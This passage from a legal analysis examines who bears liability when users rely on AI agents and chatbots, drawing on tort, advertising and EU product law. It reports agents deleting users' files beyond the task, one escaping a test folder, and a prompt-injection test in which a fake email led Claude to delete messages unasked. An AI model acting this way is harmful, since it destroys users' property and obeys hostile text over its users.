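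The drafters consider non-commercial users less likely to be at fault than commercial ones, although Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that this depends on the context. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) identifies the type of user and how far they verified the output as the passage's main themes. A business can test an agent before relying on it and train its staff to use it, so a court can reasonably expect more from the business.

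A commercial user is not always an expert. A florist who lets an agent send her invoices is using it commercially, but may know less about software than a retired engineer who uses one to organise his holiday photographs. Baude is also hard to classify, because he was using Claude for work, to prepare to teach. It is probably better to ask what someone with the same training, doing the same task, would have understood about the risk.

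The statement does not bind judges, but it may influence them. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. In *AA v. Persons Unknown* (2019), a High Court judge used the taskforce's analysis in treating bitcoin as property. Vos said that few cases about AI liability had yet reached the courts, so a judge who has to decide one will have little other guidance on careless users.

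### The page that Moffatt did not check

A Canadian tribunal has ruled on whether a customer should have double-checked what a company's chatbot told him. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot wrongly answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on bereavement travel, which stated that the airline did not accept requests after the trip.

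Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the reduction within a week, but did not receive it. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a claimant to prove, among other things, that he reasonably relied on a careless and misleading statement. Air Canada argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why its page on bereavement travel was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which part was accurate. Rivers awarded him $650.88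 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The chatbot's wrong answer included a link to the correct information, but Rivers still found that Moffatt was reasonable not to check it. His reasoning should help users of agents. If an agent reports that it will change only page numbers, its maker will struggle to argue that the user should have believed a help article instead.

A developer could fairly object that the ruling has little weight as precedent. It comes from a small claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind courts. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, giving no evidence about how its chatbot worked and failing to produce the contract terms it relied on. Moffatt had also asked about the airline's own refund policy, which customers expect it to describe correctly. Relying on the same chatbot for advice on inheritance tax would have been less reasonable.

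The type of claim also mattered. Moffatt had to prove reasonable reliance, so a finding that a reasonable customer would have clicked the link could have defeated the whole claim. A user who sues over a defect in an agent is usually safer, because in most places the user's own carelessness would only reduce the award.

### A reader who already had doubts

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the user's knowledge helped OpenAI's defence. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT's summary falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled against him without a trial.

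Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he sat on the foundation's board and had seen several of OpenAI's disclaimers. He knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things and that this version's training data ended before the lawsuit began. Within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact, and the court found that no reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" would have taken this output as fact without trying to verify it. The reasons Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) gives for the result include the disclaimers and Riehl's admission that he did not believe the output.

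The court considered a reasonable reader who had Riehl's past experience with ChatGPT and had seen the same disclaimers. This fits the ordinary rule of judging people by the facts available to them, but it makes the ruling harder to extend to other users. A first-time user who had never caught ChatGPT in an error and knew nothing about the subject would have had much less reason to doubt the answer.

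The case was also weak because Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages and offered no evidence of what a careful company in OpenAI's position would have done differently. Goldman thinks the case therefore offers only limited guidance, but he warns that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, this kind of lawsuit has no future. A year later, Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, still saw open questions about reasonable reliance and the importance of disclaimers.

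In *Walters*, Riehl's doubts protected Walters because a false accusation does little harm if its only reader disbelieves it. A company that wants to use the case against an agent's user would have to explain why it applies to a deletion, which does the same damage whether or not the user trusts the agent.

The company would also have to specify what the user knew. Riehl knew that ChatGPT might invent facts about a lawsuit, which is what it did. Baude presumably knew that AI makes mistakes and might have expected some wrong page numbers, but that does not mean he should have expected to lose his syllabus. A disclaimer that "AI can make mistakes" does not specifically warn of that kind of loss either. Whether it would be an adequate warning is a separate question of product law.

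### Invented citations in court

The largest group of rulings on people who trusted AI too much concerns court filings that cite cases a chatbot made up. Both lawyers and people representing themselves have submitted such filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a database of these decisions and had found 2,334 worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He logged 462 in the first quarter of that year, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

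*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of these cases involve people without lawyers, although more than 800 involve lawyers. In the United States, the split was about 60 to 40 in June, according to *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026). Law360 Canada counted 111 Canadian decisions, and in 87 of them people representing themselves had filed the false citations. The database covers only the cases a judge noticed and wrote about, so it can't show how often people file invented citations or how often they check and catch them.

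The best-known ruling is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. One of them, Steven Schwartz, had testified that he did not realise ChatGPT could make up cases. Castel nonetheless held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate, and found that the two had deliberately avoided confirming their suspicions and had misled the court. He ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000.

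People without lawyers have to check their citations too. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who files a document to make a reasonable inquiry first. Guidance from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma says expressly that this covers people representing themselves, who certify that the authorities they cite exist. Frank Unstructured's *AI sanction cases archive* (2025) describes *Hanson v. Nest Home Lending*, in which a federal magistrate judge in Colorado found that plaintiffs without a lawyer had not been objectively reasonable in relying on false citations. Appeal courts in two states reached similar conclusions in 2026. In *Dineen/Shibata v. Kotchka*, Furuya (2026) criticised an Arizona man who had challenged the handling of his mother's will with citations he had not checked. In *Sheerer v. Panas*, described in California Attorney's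 Fees' *First District Court Of Appeal Publishes Opinion Informing In Pro Per Litigants*, a California court held non-lawyers to the rules it had developed for lawyers.

Judges have been more sympathetic when choosing the penalty. The court in *Sheerer* imposed none, and neither did another California court that warned about "blind reliance" on AI in a 2025 ruling, reproduced in SoCal Appellate's *No AI sanctions here* (2025). The magistrate judge in *Hanson* recommended striking some of the plaintiffs' filings, but also sending the plaintiffs to a free legal clinic. A bankruptcy judge told a debtor that he should have made a reasonable inquiry but found that his errors had done no harm, according to Internet Cases' *Pro se litigant cited AI hallucinated cases*. In February, Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reported that New York judges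 were also avoiding large fines for non-lawyers. By March, American courts had fined at least 24 people without lawyers since mid-2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*.

A warning can change how a court treats a user's false citations. In August 2025 a federal judge in Michigan, Hala Jarbou, told Paul Kimmel to verify his citations. He kept submitting false ones, and she fined him $100 for each, or $2,900 in total, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025). That was more than the $2,500 the Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay for failing to check a brief and being less than forthcoming about it. In May 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a man's whole lawsuit after he repeatedly ignored warnings, according to Mealey's *11th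 Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Case For Repeated Errors, Fake Cites* (2026). Once a judge has told someone that his citations are false, the other side can show that he actually knew of the problem and no longer has to rely on constructive knowledge.

Leniency towards beginners may also be declining. In August 2026 a California appeals court ordered a married couple without a lawyer to pay their opponents' legal fees for the appeal, as reported in California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026).

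### Whether the filing cases apply to agents

The litigants in these rulings had a duty that most users of agents don't have. A court rule required them to make an inquiry before filing, because a judge and an opponent would otherwise waste time looking for cases that do not exist. Someone who asks an agent to correct his own lecture notes certifies nothing to anyone, and only has to take reasonable care of his own property. A developer defending a claim like Baude's might argue that if someone with no legal training has to know that AI output needs checking, a law professor does too, but this would ignore the difference in duty.

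The litigants also had a chance to check the chatbot's draft, which had no effect until they filed it. Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, runs a free tool that checks whether a cited case exists. In Judge Hand's formula, the burden of the precaution was a few minutes' work, and checking would have prevented the harm.

An agent can do damage at the moment it makes a mistake. The agent Cross describes reportedly deleted about 466 files a second, too fast for anyone to review the deletions as they happened. The UK drafters recognise that agents complete parts of a task "with minimal human input", in the words of A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. A user who has no chance to check an action is not careless for failing to check it, but may have been careless in setting up the agent.

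The question is therefore what Baude knew, or had reason to know, when he gave the instruction. He could have foreseen that his computer might lose files somehow, so the missing backup remains the developer's best argument. To blame him for giving Claude the folder at all, the developer would need more specific evidence, such as a message on his screen stating that Claude could permanently delete anything in it.

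The filing cases are a closer match when an agent prepares something and leaves the user to send it. Suppose an agent drafts a tax return and the user submits it without opening it. He had time to read it, and the tax authority holds him responsible for what he signs. If the return lists a child he doesn't have, a court could easily find that he should have noticed. But reading the return would probably not have helped him if the agent had applied the wrong depreciation rule to his rental flat.

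Legal filings contain the same range of errors. Hicks distinguishes a fake citation, which a lookup tool will catch, from a weak argument, which only a lawyer who knows the case will catch. Most of the rulings against people without lawyers concern fake or badly misstated cases, which a person can find without legal training. These rulings are therefore weak support for blaming an ordinary user who missed an error that only an expert would have recognised.

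A user's own earlier accident would strengthen the company's case, much as the judge's warning strengthened the case against Kimmel. If an agent deletes the wrong folder on Monday and the user gives it the same access on Tuesday, he can no longer say he had no reason to expect another mistake. Other people's accidents matter less, because the company would have to show that a reasonable person would have heard of them. As more stories like Baude's circulate, though, ignorance of the risk will become harder to excuse. Better agents would help the user's case, because someone whose agent has handled a thousand files without a mistake has good reason to trust it with the next one.

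## What a reasonable consumer may expect

Suppose Baude had permanently lost his syllabus and told a jury that he never expected Claude to delete it. His expectation could matter to three separate questions. Each is answered from the viewpoint of a different imaginary person, and lawyers give these people confusingly similar names.

Baude's own standard of care is that of a **reasonable user**. In product law, a design can be defective if it is less safe than an **ordinary consumer** would expect. In advertising law, a court asks whether an advertisement would probably mislead a **reasonable consumer**.

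The answers can differ without contradicting each other. A jury could find that ordinary people don't expect an agent to delete a syllabus while correcting page numbers, and also that a careful professor backs up his syllabus. Baude would then win on the defect but lose part of his award. Buyers of an agent that never damaged a file might still get some of their money back if its advertising was misleading.

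### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. The risk-utility test compares the dangers of a design with its benefits. The Supreme Court of California adopted both tests in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), and a claimant there can win under either. The court thought the consumer-expectations test was too weak on its own because consumers often have no idea how safe a product could be.

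Under the risk-utility test in *Barker*, a jury may consider how serious the danger is, how likely it is, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had. Once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In states that follow the *Restatement (Third)*, the claimant usually has to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

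In *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), the Supreme Court of California limited the consumer-expectations test. Terri Soule was driving her Camaro in 1984 when a Datsun skidded into her path. The collision tore loose a bracket that held the left front wheel, and the wheel collapsed backwards and crumpled the floor under the pedals, breaking both her ankles. At the trial, experts argued over the weld, the frame and the force of the crash. The judge told the jurors they could use either test, and they awarded Soule $1.65 million.

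The Supreme Court held that the judge should have given the jury only the risk-utility test, because an ordinary driver does not know how a car's frame should behave in a collision at a particular speed and angle. Soule kept her award anyway, because the two sides had fought the case almost entirely over expert evidence and the jury had probably not relied on what consumers expect.

The court refused General Motors' request to abolish the consumer-expectations test, or at least to rule it out for complex products. Drivers may know little about suspension, but they reasonably expect a car not to explode while idling at a stoplight. A jury could find such a car defective at once, and the manufacturer could not defend it with expert evidence about the merits of the design. The choice of test therefore depends on whether jurors can judge the particular failure from everyday experience.

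Two later airbag cases show that whether the consumer-expectations test applies can depend on how the product failed. In *Pruitt v. General Motors Corp.* (1999), an airbag went off in a low-speed collision and injured the driver. The California Court of Appeal refused to apply the test because most people have no everyday experience of when an airbag should inflate. In *McCabe v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2002), an airbag failed to inflate in what the driver described as a head-on crash, and another panel of the same court thought a jury might be able to apply the test.

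### Which test suits a deleted file

Courts have not yet chosen between these tests for an agent that deletes a document when asked to correct its page numbers. The user's lawyer would compare the deletion to the car exploding at the stoplight. Anyone who has used a word processor knows roughly what correcting page numbers involves, and that it should not delete the document.

*Soule* describes an earlier case, *Akers v. Kelly Co.* (1985), in which a spring-loaded plate on a loading dock flew apart and injured a worker several hours after a forklift had struck it. Few jurors would have known anything about such plates, but the appeals court thought a sensible juror could still conclude, "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that."

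The consumer-expectations test would also help with Baude's main problem, which is that outsiders don't know why Claude deleted his files. Under *Barker*, a claimant can often prove a defect from the circumstances of an accident even if nobody can identify the exact fault. Baude might still need an expert to show that Claude, rather than a syncing error, deleted the files, and *Soule* allows expert evidence on causes.

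The developer would reply that agents are too new for people to have settled expectations of them. An ordinary user can't say whether one lost file in 10,000 tasks is unacceptable or close to the best the technology can do. The user's own expectation is not enough either. In *Rosburg v. Minnesota Mining & Manufacturing Co.* (1986), which *Soule* also describes, a woman testified that she had expected her breast implants to last a lifetime without leaking. She lost because her surgeon and another expert said some failures were to be expected.

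A footnote to *Soule* partly answers the novelty argument. If a product has a limited group of users, their expectations count, and an expert may tell the jury what those expectations are. A user could therefore offer evidence of what people who use office agents expect, even if no juror had ever used one.

The developer's better argument is that an agent's ability to delete files is useful. Someone who asks an agent to clear out duplicate photographs wants it to delete them, and every restriction makes the agent slower or less capable. Only the risk-utility test takes those drawbacks into account.

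That test might still favour the user. Suppose expected losses are 50 cents per user, the invented figure used earlier, and keeping deleted files for 30 days would cost 20 cents per user and reduce those losses to 5 cents. The developer could have prevented 45 cents of harm for 20 cents, so it would struggle to defend a design that erased files at once. Asking for permission before every change might prevent the whole 50 cents of harm but waste $10 of each user's time, so a developer could reasonably leave that out.

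The risk-utility test may also protect users better as agents become familiar. If stories like Baude's convince the public that agents lose files, an agent that loses files will perform as consumers expect. Under *Barker*, its design could still be defective if an inexpensive change would have prevented the losses. A sensible claimant in California would argue under both tests.

The consumer-expectations test seems to fit Baude's accident well because the task was simple and the result was absurd. It fits less well when the agent must use judgment. Suppose a user asks it to remove duplicate drafts, and it keeps the older of two nearly identical versions. Jurors would need to know how the agent compares documents, and what drawbacks a more cautious method would have had, before they could call that a defect.

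Neither test helps unless the user has suffered a kind of harm that strict liability covers. Terri Soule's broken ankles were that kind of harm, but Baude would first have to persuade the court that deleting his files was damage to property.

### Advertising that the terms contradict

Suppose a company advertises that its agent will finish your paperwork while you are at lunch, but its terms tell users to check everything the agent does. A user who relied on the advertisement might sue for false advertising. Under California's consumer protection laws, the user would have to show that the advertisement was likely to deceive reasonable consumers.

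The company would point to its terms. The Ninth Circuit (2008), the federal appeals court that covers California, considered a similar defence in *Williams v. Gerber Products*. Gerber sold "Fruit Juice Snacks" for toddlers in a package picturing oranges, peaches, strawberries and cherries. The only juice in the product was white grape juice from concentrate, according to *Truthful Statements Cannot Always Cure a False or Misleading One* (2009). The trial judge dismissed the parents' lawsuit, partly because the ingredients were printed on the side.

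The appeals court reinstated the case against Gerber. In a passage that Tushnet (2008) quotes, the court rejected the idea that shoppers should "look beyond misleading representations on the front of the box" to find the truth in small print. It reasoned that shoppers expect an ingredient list to confirm the front of the package and add detail, so a manufacturer cannot mislead them on the front and then use the list as a "shield for liability for the deception". The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and Gerber could still have tried to prove that its package misled nobody.

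The Ninth Circuit has since narrowed the rule. In *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), a customer complained that the words "Nature Fusion" on Pantene shampoo implied it contained only natural ingredients. Foley's *Additional Information on Back of Packaging can Defeat Deceptive Labelling Claim* explains that a company may rely on its back label unless the front is unambiguously deceptive. The customer lost because "Nature Fusion" could mean a mixture of natural and synthetic ingredients, and the back label supported that reading.

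An agent's advertising may be ambiguous enough for the terms to clarify, or specific enough for the terms to contradict. "Helps with your paperwork" doesn't specify how much the user has to do, and a company could reasonably explain the rest in its terms. "Finishes your paperwork while you are at lunch" implies that the user can leave. A term that requires him to check every change contradicts that, much as Gerber's ingredient list contradicted the pictures of fruit. The user's argument may even be stronger than the parents' argument against Gerber, since a shopper can turn a package around in a few seconds, but reading an app's terms takes far longer.

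Companies can also defend vague praise as puffery, meaning a boast too general for anyone to rely on. Calling an agent "brilliant" is probably puffery, but the claim that it can edit a folder unsupervised is specific enough to test. Whether a word is puffery also depends on its context. Tushnet notes that "nutritious" might have been puffery on its own, but the court considered it together with the rest of Gerber's packaging.

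A user who wins an advertising claim might recover only part of a subscription fee, even after losing a year's work. The advertisement could be more useful as evidence in a product liability case, because under the *Restatement (Third)* a court weighing a product's design can consider the expectations that its marketing created. A company that told users they could go to lunch would also have trouble persuading a jury that Baude was careless for doing so.

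### Tesla's "Autopilot" name

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought the closest case so far, against Tesla, over product names that suggested more independence than the instructions allowed. From May 2021, Tesla advertised driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Its website said the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars needed constant supervision, and in November 2023 the DMV filed accusations that put Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state at risk.

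Tesla's defence resembled Gerber's. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024), Tesla's lawyers argued that the company had told drivers in numerous disclosures to supervise the car. They also argued that "capability" referred to what the cars could do after future software updates. An administrative law judge, who hears disputes involving government agencies, let the case continue.

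After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the judge found the names misleading. The Daily Dot quotes the judge's view that a reasonable consumer would probably believe such a car could travel safely "without a human driver's constant, undivided attention". The judge proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department accepted the findings that December but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and said it would suspend the dealer licence only if Tesla failed to deal with the word "Autopilot" within 60 days.

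In February, the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept both licences. Tesla had already renamed the other feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". But that same month it asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the order, which it called "deeply flawed", according to Konnath's *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (2026).

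The new name puts the limit next to the claim, where a buyer will see it. An agent's developer could do the same by stating in the advertisement that someone must review the agent's work. That would weaken a false advertising claim against the developer and make it easier to argue that a user who left the agent unattended was careless. It would also make the product less attractive to the many people who want an agent they don't have to watch.

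The DMV case was about marketing, and nobody had to prove an accident. *Benavides v. Tesla*, by contrast, concerned a fatal crash, and a federal jury found the company 33 percent responsible for it, Stempel reports in *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The DMV has no authority over office software, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising of most products. In 2025 it finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised an AI service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The company had to pay $193,000 and stop claiming that the service performed like a human lawyer unless it had evidence.

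Customers who sue on their own behalf may also have trouble suing as a group. Tesla buyers in California alleged that the company had misled them about whether their cars had the hardware for full self-driving. A trial judge let thousands of them sue together because they had probably seen the claim on Tesla's website. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The judges thought there were too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen. They did not decide whether the advertising was false, and the buyers have asked the full court to review the decision, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

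The same problem could be worse for agents. Many people first encounter an agent as a new button in a chat app they already use, and may never have seen an advertisement for it. Few of them would hire a lawyer to recover a $20 subscription fee, so a false advertising claim may be practical only if they can sue as a group.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European law also defines a defect by what people may expect, but it makes the defect easier to prove. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability directive from 1985. A directive requires each member state to achieve a particular result through its own laws, so a user would normally sue under his own country's law.

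The EU's Product Liability Directive covers software whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. This largely avoids the American dispute over whether an online agent is a product or a service. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. If a business builds an agent on another company's defective model, the user may be able to claim the full loss from either company. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

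Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge that entitlement by what the public at large may legitimately demand, so a company could not excuse an unsafe agent by showing that users had learned to expect little from it. The relevant circumstances include how the company presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and how any ability to keep learning affects its safety.

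The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose and guide courts in interpreting it, address two likely defences. Under the recitals, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes caused by a user's lack of concentration, and a warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer would therefore gain little by adding "check all changes" to the terms of an agent that erased documents at random.

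According to the European Parliament's summary, people can claim for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property; and the destruction or corruption of data "not used for professional purposes". The last category is a clear improvement for someone whose agent deletes family photographs. It would not have helped Baude even if EU law had applied, because he used his lecture notes for work. According to the recitals, data used for both work and private life is excluded too.

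The amount may also be small. A photographer's bill for restoring the family pictures would be a financial loss, but whether the owner can claim for their sentimental value depends on national law. If he can restore them from a backup for free, he may have no financial loss. The directive does not cover purely financial harm. An agent that pays the wrong person or books the wrong flight has not destroyed any data or property, so the user would need a claim in contract or negligence.

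**Proof.** The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. But if he shows that his claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if

- the company fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- the product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use.

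Suppose a user asks an agent to rename his holiday photographs and it erases them. He could argue that this was an obvious malfunction, and would then not have to explain what went wrong inside the model. If the court disagreed, he could rely on another presumption for technically complex cases if he showed that a defect was likely and that proof was excessively difficult even after disclosure. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with logs showing that he had told the agent to erase the photographs.

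Article 13 allows a court to reduce or remove the company's liability if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone who carelessly fails to install an update that would have prevented the harm. National law determines the size of the reduction, so results may vary between countries much as they do between American states. The company cannot reduce what it owes the user by showing that a third party also contributed to the damage, though it may be able to recover some of the money from that party later.

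The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", to "after 8 December". Agents already on the market before then stay under the old rules at first, but an update that substantially changes an agent could bring it under the new rules. This may happen often because developers update their models every few months.

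Member states have until 9 December to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a country misses the deadline, a user there could not rely directly on the directive to sue a developer, because an unimplemented directive does not create obligations between private parties. The national court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible. If that did not give the user a remedy, they might be able to claim compensation from the state.

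## What users must be warned about

For years, ChatGPT and Claude have displayed a notice in small print under the message box that the AI can make mistakes and that users should check its answers. Anthropic could argue that it warned Baude this way before he lost his syllabus. Whether this is enough depends on the duty to warn, which requires a seller to tell users about risks that the seller knows or should know about and that users would not recognise themselves.

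### What the user has to prove

A company must warn users only about risks it knew about or could have discovered. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, the Supreme Court of California let manufacturers defend against a strict liability claim by showing that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold the product.

That defence would rarely help an agent's developer, because developers know about the main risks and have published research on them. One of these is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent obeys them as if they came from the user. In August 2025 Anthropic reported testing such attacks on a version of Claude that works inside the Chrome browser. Without new safeguards, 23.6 percent of the attacks succeeded. In one, a fake security email led Claude to delete the user's messages without asking.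 The safeguards reduced the rate to 11.2 percent, and later models did better.

The user must also have been unlikely to recognise the danger without help. Prompt injection easily meets this requirement because the injected text may be invisible on the page. Deletion is a less clear case because users expect it when they ask an agent to remove duplicate photographs, but not when they ask for new page numbers.

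A warning must also be adequate. It has to appear where the user will probably see it and explain what could happen, how bad it could be and how to avoid it. A notice such as "This agent can permanently delete any file in the folder you choose, so copy the folder first" would have told Baude what he needed to know, unlike "AI can make mistakes".

A company can't list everything that might go wrong. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a federal appeals court pointed out that the main drawback of a longer label is that it takes more of the reader's time and attention, since each extra item makes the others easier to miss. An agent can fail in hundreds of ways, so a sensible developer would focus its warnings on the few that are serious, hard to reverse and unexpected.

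Finally, the user must show that an adequate warning would have prevented the harm. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a mother gave her baby children's aspirin, and he developed Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that left him severely disabled. The label warned of the syndrome in English, which she could not read. The Supreme Court of California held that the company did not have to print the warning in Spanish, and that any flaw in the English wording could not have caused the injury because she had not relied on it. Similarly, a user who never opened an agent's help pages would gain little by criticising their wording, and would do better to argue that the company should have put the warning where he would see it.

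### Obvious dangers and safer alternatives

A seller does not have to warn people about obvious dangers. New York courts have rejected failure-to-warn claims over diving headfirst into a pool four feet deep and over peering closely into a running machine. A developer might argue that the same rule applies to agents, because everyone knows that computers lose files.

A federal appeals court considered the limits of this argument in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1999, reproduced on FindLaw). Luis Liriano was 17, had recently immigrated to the United States and had worked in a supermarket's meat department for a week. Nobody had taught him to use the meat grinder, and he had used it only two or three times when it caught his hand. Hobart had sold it with a safety guard, but the guard came off while the supermarket owned the grinder. There was no warning on the grinder to use it only with a guard.

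Hobart argued that anyone can see that a meat grinder is dangerous. The judges thought that might be true, but said a warning can also tell people that they don't have to take the risk. They compared a road sign that warns of a steep slope, which drivers can see for themselves, with one that also directs them to a flatter road they may not know about. A jury could find that some workers did not know that guards existed, that they came with the grinders, or that the grinders should be used only with them. Hobart could have told those workers at little expense.

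The same reasoning undermines the argument that everyone knows computers lose files. Baude presumably knew that, but he may not have known of a safer way to do the job. If the app could have worked on a copy of the folder, or had a setting that blocked deletion, a useful warning would have included that.

Judge Jon Newman agreed with the result but was unsure that New York's highest court would. He noted that a driver can take another road more easily than a supermarket employee can insist on another machine. In this respect an agent's user is more like the driver, since he can usually copy a folder in a few seconds. Newman also noticed an odd incentive to leave out guards, since a manufacturer that fitted one might have to warn about its removal, while a manufacturer that never did might escape liability. He doubted that manufacturers would act on this incentive, partly because a notice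 costs so little.

Hobart would not automatically have won on obviousness just because Liriano had used the grinder before. In a more recent ruling summarised by New York Appellate Digest, an appeals court refused to dismiss a failure-to-warn claim by someone who had used a router, a power tool for cutting wood, once before being injured by it. A jury had to decide whether the user knew enough about the router's specific hazards. Similarly, someone who has used an agent to summarise a document may have learned nothing about how it handles deletion.

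### Would the user have followed a better warning?

Users who have just lost a year's work will usually say they would have made a copy if told to. They may sincerely believe this and still be wrong.

Some states address this with a **heeding presumption**. It grew out of a comment in the *Restatement (Second)* that lets a seller who gives an adequate warning assume that users will read and follow it. Courts in Texas, New Jersey and elsewhere apply the same assumption in the user's favour, presuming that he would have followed an adequate warning if he had received one. In *Coffman v. Keene Corp.* (1993), the Supreme Court of New Jersey thought this would encourage manufacturers to give warnings and spare claimants from giving speculative, self-serving testimony. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence that the user would have ignored the warning.

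California's courts do not presume that a user would have obeyed an adequate warning, so a claimant there has to prove it. Texas uses the presumption but limits it. *General Motors Corp. v. Saenz* (1993) concerned a fatal accident in an overloaded truck. General Motors had warned against exceeding the weight limit, and the Supreme Court of Texas refused to presume that people who had disregarded a sound warning would have obeyed a more prominent one.

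The court in *Liriano* reached a similar result by different reasoning. Hobart objected that Liriano had offered no evidence that a warning would have made a difference. The judges replied that Hobart's failure to warn was negligent precisely because it tended to cause this kind of injury, so Hobart had to produce evidence that the missing warning was not the cause. It produced none. In a footnote, the judges acknowledged a New York decision suggesting that the claimant must still persuade the jury.

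Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in their paper *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, objected that this reasoning effectively makes the defendant prove that a warning would have made no difference. Both were practising lawyers, and Bowbeer worked for the manufacturer 3M. Their criticism is somewhat persuasive in Liriano's case, because a 17-year-old in his first week might have used the grinder anyway if his boss had told him to.

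No boss was supervising Baude, and the precaution was easy. In Texas or New Jersey, Anthropic would need evidence about his habits, such as a record that he had closed several specific warnings about deletion and carried on. In California, Baude might show that he normally copied important folders before installing new software.

In *Liriano*, however, the jury put only 5 percent of the defendants' liability on Hobart and 95 percent on the supermarket. A second jury found Liriano one-third responsible for his own injury.

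### Expert users

Companies generally do not have to warn professionals about dangers that are well known in their profession. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a trained air-conditioning technician sued because heating a refrigerant had exposed him to a toxic gas. The Supreme Court of California held that the manufacturer had no duty to warn him, whether or not he personally knew of the danger, because people with his training could be expected to know of it.

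When a company also sells a product to beginners, its warnings have to take them into account. According to Lexplug, a site that summarises cases, the federal appeals court in *Burke v. Spartanics* judged the duty to warn by what the manufacturer could foresee about users in general, including novices, rather than by what the injured man knew. His knowledge mattered to causation, since a warning does little for someone who already knows about the danger.

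A developer that sells the same agent to programmers and history teachers would have to write its warnings for the teachers. If the agent escaped from a test folder through a directory junction, the programmer in Cross's report could point out that the warnings didn't mention junctions. But he would struggle to win if his messages showed that he already knew an agent might follow one.

### Warnings that stop with the deployer

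A developer that supplies its model to a deployer may explain the risks only in technical documents that the deployer's engineers read.

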